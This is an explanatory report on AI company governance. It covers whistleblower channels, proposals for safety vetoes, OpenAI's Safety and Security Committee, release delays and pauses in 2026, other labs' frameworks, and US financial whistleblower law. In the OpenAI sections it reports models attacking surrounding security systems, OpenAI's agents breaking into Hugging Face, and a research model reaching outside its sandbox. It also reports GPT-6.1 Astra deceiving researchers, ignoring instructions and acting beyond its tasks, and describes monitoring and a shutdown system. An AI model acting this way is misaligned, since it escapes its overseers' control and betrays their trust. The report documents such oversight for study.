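There is little good evidence on whether AI staff know about these channels or trust them. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and reports that "a large share" did not know of or understand their company's system. One person said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives neither the number of people interviewed nor the percentage behind "a large share", so it is unclear how common this lack of awareness or distrust is.

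AIWI has since developed a survey with Coventry University, open to employees of several leading AI companies, and plans to publish a report on it. The survey should give a better idea of the problem, although employees who choose to answer a whistleblower group may be more worried than their colleagues.

AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. A company could cite these as examples of the leaks it fears, and a critic could cite them as proof that internal reporting channels do not work. Judging between these readings would require knowing how many of the insiders had tried the internal channel first, and how many other concerns companies had settled quietly.

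### When the company judges itself

The companies' argument is strongest when leaders want to know about a fault they haven't noticed, and weaker when the warning is about their own decisions. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of policy breaches and also approves releases with the chief executive. An employee who thinks a release broke the policy may therefore be reporting it to someone who approved it. Employees can reduce this problem by choosing a different recipient, but that person may be an executive who also wanted the release.

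Koch (2026), who leads AIWI, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals show the danger of letting companies regulate themselves. Whether or not OpenAI retaliated, it judged its own accusations against the three researchers.

Critics of internal reporting also cite retaliation figures, such as AIWI's report that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first raised their concerns internally. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, including about three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021, so internal reporters would make up most of the retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier. There is still reason to think it is riskier, because a company can retaliate only against people it knows have raised concerns.

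Legal protection for internal reports also depends on the statute. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, does not protect people from retaliation if they have reported only to their employer. Under a law like that, an employee who followed a company's advice to report internally first could have no protection. S. 1792 and SB 53 avoid this problem by covering reports to managers.

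Where no statute applies, staff depend on the company's promise not to retaliate, and AIWI found no language in OpenAI's policy that would make that promise binding. OpenAI says it may discipline or dismiss people who retaliate, but it offers the whistleblower no compensation or independent hearing.

### Possible repairs

Companies could answer many of these objections without sending secrets outside by letting staff write directly to independent directors, who have no job in management. Anthropic guarantees that a board member receives reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, a safety concern can reach the board's committee, but the compliance team or the experts it consults may decide not to send it there. However, independent directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise.

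A company could appoint an outsider to investigate a serious complaint against its leaders. It could choose that person using rules similar to Anthropic's for the outsiders who review its risk reports. Those reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and their organisation should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. They must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to publish their criticism. The annual outside review that Anthropic has promised is more limited, because it checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

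The company could also write its promise not to retaliate into employment contracts. A clause could forbid dismissal because of a report, require the company to prove that it had another reason, and protect the employee's shares. Employers might object that this would turn ordinary disputes about performance into lawsuits. But a company that already makes this promise would only be letting someone else decide whether it has kept it. If the company refuses to add the clause, staff have good reason to get legal advice before relying on the policy.

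None of these fixes would settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI warns staff that it may not resolve every safety concern to their satisfaction, because people can disagree in good faith.

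## Proposals to let a safety team or committee block a release

When safety staff and executives at an AI company disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the executives normally decide. Under a veto, the company could not release a model unless the safety staff agreed. Few people have proposed this. Most writers on risk management at AI companies would instead give safety staff better information or direct access to the board, and leave the decision with executives or directors.

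### Who has asked for a veto

The two clearest requests for a veto respond to the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. Under that version, as under the current one, the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the company's leadership made the decisions. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash (2024) asked OpenAI to give "veto power" on "model development and deployment decisions" to the group's chair and the head of the Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

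Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that he "would have said that all four groups should be veto points", meaning the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. All four would have to approve a risky release, and each would have a "big red button" to stop work in an emergency. He argued that such a rule would have prevented the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers advised against but could not stop. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one disaster how many safe launches the engineers would also have stopped.

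Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has written several of the main papers on the subject but does not recommend a veto. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss a committee that would help assess a model's risks and, depending on its power, "might even be able to veto or at least delay deployment decisions". They present this as an option, and they expect many companies to oppose a committee whose decisions bind them.

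*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a risk management model from other industries. The people who build AI systems manage the risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board. Neither the specialists nor the auditors can stop a release. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also propose internal audit to help directors oversee the company. Directors who learn that executives keep putting profit before safety can replace the chief executive, but they have to choose to do it.

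For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and non-profits about 50 possible practices, but not about a veto. Of those who answered each question, 81% wanted a risk committee on the board, 79% wanted a chief risk officer, and 92% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities. Asked what was missing from the list, one person came close to suggesting a veto. In the researchers' paraphrase, companies should make sure that no "single person or group" can deploy an advanced system that governance bodies have found potentially harmful or illegal.

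Two newer proposals are bolder but were not written for company releases. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI, and proposes that if junior technical staff suspect an extreme and imminent danger, "they should possess the authority to immediately halt the training run". Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, call for "institutional veto power", which they define as "a formal authority to halt subsequent use or distribution of research" when there is a credible risk that someone will turn it into a weapon. Their proposal is aimed at universities, funders and conferences as well as companies.

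### Choices in designing a veto

A company could give a veto to one senior person or to an internal or external committee. Schuett and colleagues point out that management or the directors can dissolve an internal committee, while an external one can bind the company by contract. Even an external committee could not physically stop a release. If the company went ahead, it would owe whatever penalty the contract set, and it might choose to pay if it expected billions from the launch. In 2023, the only ethics board with binding powers that Schuett and colleagues knew of was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

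A veto that covers only public release can come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project's board to approve a model before training, after the first phase of training, before staff use it, and whenever it gets access to new systems or data. At each point, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead is safe.

A veto can be triggered by a fixed threshold or left to a committee's judgment. METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve company safety policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Such conditions often depend on thresholds, which Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes as marking "a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible". A fixed threshold makes it harder for a committee to block a model arbitrarily, or for executives to dismiss a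 clear result. But it covers only dangers that someone foresaw, and Mowshowitz thinks the unforeseen ones are probably the most important. A company could use both approaches by making refusal automatic above a threshold and letting the committee decide below it.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a committee that needs a large majority may fail to reach a decision. The release would then go ahead if the committee had to vote to block it, but not if the company needed the committee's approval. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the second, more cautious approach and would require more than a simple majority of the board to approve a release.

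Someone may also have the power to override the committee's refusal. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the directors override it if they reach the same voting majority as the committee. The committee would then have a veto over the executives but not over the directors. An override leaves a useful record only if the rules require one, such as a signed statement of reasons sent to every director and a regulator. The committee could also publish its refusal, which would make an override more embarrassing.

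Finally, whoever holds the veto needs protection from the people they may have to refuse. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special panel could choose a committee's first members and that the committee could choose their successors. Members should be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaching the committee's rules, and never because the company disliked a decision. As a way to limit the company's financial leverage, they point to Meta, which pays for its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust. If employees hold the veto, their contracts would also need to protect their jobs and shares.

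### One doubtful test under three rules

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday the safety team finishes a test in which 40 people without scientific training try to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Six of the 20 who used the model produced a workable plan, compared with two of the 20 who used only a search engine. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance nearly one time in four. A bigger test would take three weeks.

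Under an advisory rule, the safety group recommends waiting for the bigger test. The chief executive answers that the result proves nothing and releases the model on Friday. The record contains the advice and the decision but may not contain the reasons. This can happen even when the rules about who decides are clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 75% for its release-decision procedure, which gives its safety group only an advisory role.

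With a delay power, the group can hold the model until the bigger test is finished. The chief executive waits three weeks, then decides whether to release the model, as before. The record shows who imposed the hold, on what condition, and how the company met it. The wording of the condition matters, because if it only requires the company to repeat the test, the company can release the model even if the second result is worse. OpenAI's board and its safety committee have this kind of power, according to The Decoder.

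A safety group with a veto has to make the decision itself. It can refuse until the bigger test is done, and refuse again if the result is still unclear. It can also approve the release on Friday because the evidence is weak. Either way, its choice is on record, so if the model later helps someone make a virus, investigators will question the group as well as the chief executive.

### The case for a veto, premise by premise

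Supporters of a veto argue that people who profit from a release misjudge its risk, that safety staff judge it better, and that executives ignore their advice unless it is binding.

Some testimony supports the first claim. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff who knew about unreleased models feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that high-stakes decisions should at minimum involve people without a conflict of interest.

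These are the views of worried insiders, and they do not show that executives' estimates are wrong. An executive may understand a risk and accept it because the company collects the revenue while strangers bear much of the harm. That incentive is still a good reason to limit the executive's power, but safety staff who own shares have it too. A veto holder paid only in cash would have less reason to favour a release.

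The second claim is partly true. Safety staff run the tests and know how those tests can fail, so they are usually better placed to estimate what a model can do. But skill in testing does not settle how much danger is acceptable, which Schuett and colleagues call a normative question, meaning one about values. Safety specialists are also not trained to weigh a model's benefits, such as faster medical research, against its risks. Finding out whether they make better release decisions overall would require comparing their past advice with what happened, and companies rarely publish the advice they rejected.

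The third claim is too strong, because advice sometimes works. Executives at OpenAI reportedly heard two employees' warnings about monitoring and carried on, but Schuett and colleagues credit a review committee at DeepMind, now part of Google, with a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Members of an advisory committee can also threaten to resign or to publish their objections. A more defensible claim is that companies are least likely to follow advice when a delay would hurt them most, for example when a rival is about to launch.

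Sahoo and colleagues use a simple model to argue that binding power matters. In a chain of *n* people, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/*n*, where α is the chance that each person coordinates with the others. With their default values of six people and a 95% chance, the share is about 13%. They assume that a veto raises it to 100%, without deriving or measuring that figure, so the model illustrates their argument but adds no evidence for it.

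Together, the three claims make a stronger case for a narrower power than for a general veto. Safety staff have the best claim to decide whether a test was adequate and whether the safeguards passed it, but a weaker claim to decide whether society should accept the remaining risk.

### Objections to a veto

Some critics fear that a veto would make it unclear who is accountable, because the chief executive and the committee could each blame the other after a disaster. Other teams might also check less carefully if they expected the committee to catch mistakes, as Schuett and colleagues warn about ethics boards in general. Signed decisions would make it clearer who was responsible, but less so under Mowshowitz's plan, where four groups share responsibility for every approval.

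A veto holder may also become too cautious, because the public will blame a committee for a disaster it allowed but hardly notice a useful model it held back. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a worse possibility, that someone might stop work to sabotage it. She proposes making longer pauses progressively harder. An employee who halts training would have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour, and a credible threat would go to the board within several more hours. This process suits an emergency, but an appeal to the directors would work better for a slow disagreement about evidence.

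The opposite danger is capture, when the veto holder comes to share management's interests. Schuett lists capture as a limitation of internal audit, and a veto would give management more reason to attempt it. Executives could also appoint compliant people from the start. A commenter on Akash's post argued that the power changes who gets the job, and that it is better "to have someone who'll spot problems and need to use persuasion" than a veto holder who notices nothing. This is a serious argument against adding a veto to an existing job if the chief executive appoints the person who does it. The argument is weaker if someone else makes the appointment, though a committee that chooses its own successors may end up accountable to nobody. Schuett and colleagues accept that a powerful ethics board would need oversight.

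Companies could also move work outside the veto's scope. According to Mills, people at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated keeping their most advanced models for internal use only. A committee with power only over public releases couldn't stop the company's own staff from using the most dangerous models every day. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Extending the veto to staff use and training could address this, but each extra checkpoint slows research and gives the committee more technical decisions that it could get wrong.

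The hardest objection for a single company to answer is that rivals will release anyway. If a competitor launches an equally dangerous model a month later, a veto has protected the public for only a month. Sahoo and colleagues also model this problem. In their equations, organisations that hold back lose funding to those that don't, and with the default values each settles at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A veto raises that figure in the model only because it binds every organisation at once. A single company's veto would still prevent harm from that company's own model, and the delay might be long enough to fix a safeguard. It would not stop rivals from releasing their models, and Akash, who wanted the veto, also preferred government rules that covered every company.

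### A government power to block releases

A government could apply one rule to all developers, and its officials would not depend on a company for their salaries. A court could enforce a government's refusal to allow a release, whereas a company's directors can usually rewrite an internal rule. Stan reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a government power to block releases, which companies could challenge in federal court. The White House had been considering its own system for vetting models before release since at least May, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

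However, government review can be as weak as an advisory group's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, even because it had too few testers, the developer could release the model anyway.

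Supporters of a real power to block releases still want limits on it. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the US think tank Third Way, recommends that decisions to block or release a model be "time-bound and reversible to whatever extent possible". Government officials would depend on the company's safety staff to explain the tests and point out their flaws. If those employees could lose their jobs for doing so, the government might approve a model without hearing about the test result that should have stopped it.

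## Who can stop a release at AI companies, and how often they have

AI companies decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, while Congress and the White House debate whether the government should have the power to block releases. OpenAI's rules are the easiest to examine because two state attorneys general made the company put some of them in writing.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

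OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, oversees the decision. OpenAI says that one of the first safety assessments the committee reviewed was for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

The committee's power became clearer when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have opposed the plan. They agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

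- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which controls the company by appointing and removing its directors.
- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
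- On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' profits.

Delaware's attorney general obtained nearly the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

This is formally a veto, because the committee doesn't have to say what would end the halt and the company's executives cannot overrule the committee.

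The nonprofit's board could still weaken the committee, which it gave authority in a September 2024 resolution. The California agreement requires the board to notify the attorney general before making any material change, but not to get the attorney general's consent. If OpenAI broke the agreement, California could sue it in San Francisco, but employees and members of the public have no rights under the agreement.

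It is also unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee halts it. The answer is presumably in the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence of how the committee uses its power is the testimony its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said it had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, and that this too had delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

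So the committee does more than approve decisions that executives have already made. But Kolter did not publicly identify the models, the dangers or the length of the delays. The company also agreed to wait both times, so the committee did not have to overrule anyone. Its power would be tested more if it blocked a major OpenAI launch.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who consider OpenAI's restructuring a loss for the public, quotes this testimony from the trial transcript. It accepts that OpenAI has kept its promise to let the committee halt releases, but doubts that the committee can supervise the company properly. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to helping them, although it has hired people to make grants.

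The nonprofit could give the committee its own testers, so that it would not have to rely on the company's account of a model. Under the California agreement, the company must supply the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. The nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

The campaign's other main complaint is that the nonprofit's board and the company's board overlap. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. When judging a release, the other committee members therefore had to ignore the profits they had to consider as company directors. Two directors who joined both boards in July also run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

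Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. Even so, the description is odd because the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring it would have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and that it would publish a report on its mission at least once a year. By September it had done neither, though it had until about the end of October. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when and how the committee has delayed releases, and whether the committee knew about earlier security failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

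### Who prepares the evidence

The advisory group and the committee both need test results to judge a model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which produced many of those results, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

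The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as disbanding a team. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Specialists may test their own areas better this way. But a combination of abilities can make a model dangerous, so someone has to put the results together before the advisory group sees them.

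### The delay of Astra

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its models several times between July and October 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored code execution under tighter restrictions, then checked the other work case by case.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had "Critical" cyber capabilities. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework and covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

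OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, measured how often a model tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56%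 of runs and Astra in none.

These are large improvements, but they do not settle whether Astra was safe enough. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relied on filters, monitoring and limits on who could use the model's strongest cyber abilities. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level but had not done so. OpenAI was therefore working out what safeguards such a model needed while it decided whether Astra had them.

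OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited group of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The delay lasted about four weeks from the August announcement.

OpenAI has not named the person or body that ordered the delay or approved the release, though its framework leaves such decisions to leadership. It is not publicly known whether either of the committee's two formal requests concerned an earlier version of Astra or another specific model. Both came before Kolter's testimony in May, so they cannot have caused the August delay.

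### The September pause

The next pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, the model sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

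OpenAI's response to the September alert seems slow by its own standard. In August the company said that if monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would alert the safety, security and research teams. They were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this rule covered the September alert, the teams had the authority to stop the job about two hours earlier.

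OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It has not said who ordered the pause. The pause did not cover the sale of finished models, and OpenAI launched two of them, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, at about the time the pause began.

OpenAI has also said it paused its staff's use of a new model after incidents with long-running tasks. Most of the company's known pauses in 2026 likewise affected models not yet available to customers.

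### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

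This is the clearest known case of OpenAI giving up a planned release because of safety tests, and it is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail. But the decision cost OpenAI less than it might have, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new flagship model to sell.

Nobody has publicly established who made the decision. Leadership may have accepted a recommendation from the advisory group, or the directors' committee may have insisted. Only the second case would be evidence that the committee can stop a release that executives want.

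### OpenAI's rules since November 2026

Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each safety review, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The word "may" leaves open which decisions the group will see.

OpenAI had already introduced one such review for Astra. A model had to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before more staff could use it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls this "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane also promised that the company would slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough.

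The company has also made it easier to carry out a decision to stop. A central system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't rely on researchers to build a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier models also stops.

Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and if staff disagree, the advisory group has the final say. This power doesn't let the group block a release, but it could make it harder for executives to hide a failure relevant to one.

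Much of this is company policy, which OpenAI can change. The Preparedness Framework gives the advisory group its role in judging risks and safeguards, and also covers models that only staff use. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California's SB 53 and EU rules, leaves out the group's role and mostly covers public releases. Executives who bypassed the group might therefore break OpenAI's internal rules without breaking SB 53.

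### Anthropic

Anthropic leaves release decisions to its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, under a policy that took its current basic form in February 2026. If both have to agree, the officer can block a release that Amodei wants. But the officer is also a senior member of the company. Jared Kaplan, who held the post in 2025, is a co-founder with a large stake in Anthropic's success.

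The main outside check on Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trust has no direct role in approving a model, so it would be more useful against a chief executive who repeatedly ignored safety than against an imminent release. The founders, who include Amodei and other executives, also have their own voting share, which gives more influence to some of the people the directors are supposed to supervise.

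Anthropic finished an early version of its Claude chatbot in 2022 but did not release Claude to the public until March 2023, months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Amodei has said he was worried about starting a race. The company announced further delays in November 2026. Leaders who choose to wait can protect the public as well as a committee can, but their choice doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped them from going ahead.

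### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The safety frameworks that the other large developers published in 2025 also left the decision inside the company. Google DeepMind named several internal councils that could review and approve its plans for dealing with a dangerous capability. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their appointees, made the final decision on deploying a high-risk model. Meta gave the decision to senior leaders, who could ask for more tests or safeguards first.

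xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for reducing each major risk. That is a duty to manage a danger, which is different from a right to stop a release.

Councils and senior executives may well refuse to release a model, but the frameworks did not require companies to announce such refusals. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a company blocks releases often or never.

### The Deployment Safety Board

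Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve powerful models before either company deployed them. They set it up because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and used OpenAI's models in its own products. Disputes about whether the companies had followed the safety board's procedure contributed to the breakdown of trust between Altman and OpenAI's directors in 2023.

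One dispute concerned GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. Sam Altman told the company's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three new features of the model, according to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of him. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

The directors also learned that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. When Daniel Kokotajlo described the tests to The New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that they had and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

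Another dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said the model did not need the safety board's review. She checked with the top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who said he did not know where Altman had got that impression. The directors dismissed Altman that month, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

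Microsoft ran the Indian tests without asking the Deployment Safety Board, and the directors found out only afterwards, so neither group had a chance to stop them. Companies could make it harder to bypass reviewers by using deployment software that prevents a model from running outside the research environment until the reviewers have approved it.

### Powers and known uses

| Body | Power | Who can override it | Known uses |
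|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards and reviews release decisions | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI does not routinely publish its advice |
| OpenAI's leadership | Makes the company's release decisions | The Safety and Security Committee | Probably the delay of Astra; possibly the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | No executive; the nonprofit's board could change its authority after notifying California's attorney general | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays caused by requests for information |
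| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Approve releases | The directors, by replacing the chief executive | Anthropic has announced delays, but who insisted on them is unclear |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors; cannot block a release itself | Does not apply to individual releases | Does not apply to individual releases |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 framework) | Review and approve plans for dangerous capabilities | Not specified publicly | An earlier DeepMind committee influenced the release of AlphaFold |
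| Microsoft's AI governance executives (2025 framework) | Make the final decision on high-risk models | Senior management or the directors | Not disclosed |
| Meta's senior leaders (2025 framework) | Approve a release or ask for more safeguards | Senior management or the directors | Not disclosed |
| xAI's risk owners (2025 framework) | Manage particular risks; no stated power to block | xAI's leadership | Not disclosed |
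| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (historical) | Approved powerful models before deployment | No formal override known, but Microsoft bypassed it | Approved one of three GPT-4 features that Altman had described as approved |

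## Do legal protection and rewards work? The record in finance

US financial law has protected whistleblowers from retaliation since 2002, and since 2010 it has also paid some of them. Researchers have since counted how many whistleblowers won their cases and studied whether companies commit less fraud when an insider might report them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same burden of proof as the 2002 law and, like the 2010 law, awards double lost wages.

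### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. Enron had often fired employees who tried to report misconduct internally, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Murray v. UBS*. The act bars publicly traded companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a breach of securities law. It also requires every listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to set up a channel for complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees can use the channel anonymously, and a complaint about the chief executive's figures can reach directors without going through the chief executive.

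Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, anyone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful case can receive part of the money the agency collects. The SEC keeps whistleblowers' identities confidential, and those with a lawyer can submit tips anonymously. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can also sue directly in federal court under Dodd-Frank, whereas under Sarbanes-Oxley they must first complain to the Labor Department.

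### What a tip is worth

The SEC pays an award only if it wins sanctions of more than $1 million, and the award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Suppose an accountant reports that her company is recording sales that never happened. If the SEC orders the company to pay $12 million but collects only $10 million, her award must be between $1 million and $3 million. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that it should pay the full 30% when the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing wrong, so she can expect $3 million.

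If she waited three years to report, she would lose that presumption, and the SEC might pay her 15%, or $1.5 million. If the company owed only $900,000, she would get nothing. She would also get nothing if the company never paid, which happened to one whistleblower whose information had saved investigators a lot of time, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

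The SEC's total payments to whistleblowers vary greatly from year to year. It made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). It paid about $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2024 it paid $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and in fiscal 2023 it paid about $600 million.

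A few large awards make up much of each total. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reported one in April, and WFTV's *Whistleblower’s tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case* (2026) reported another in June. Without those two, the average award in fiscal 2026 was about $1.4 million. Many claimants receive nothing. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of that year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

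Awards also depend on how actively the agency enforces the law. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and won orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). The number of actions was 22% lower than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. Awards come after the cases that fund them, so the decline could reduce payments for several years.

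### Digital Realty and people who report only to their employer

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers that his supervisor had removed internal controls in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley. The company fired him, and he alleged retaliation. He did not file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within the 180 days allowed. Seven months after the alleged retaliation, he sued under Dodd-Frank instead, according to SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind*.

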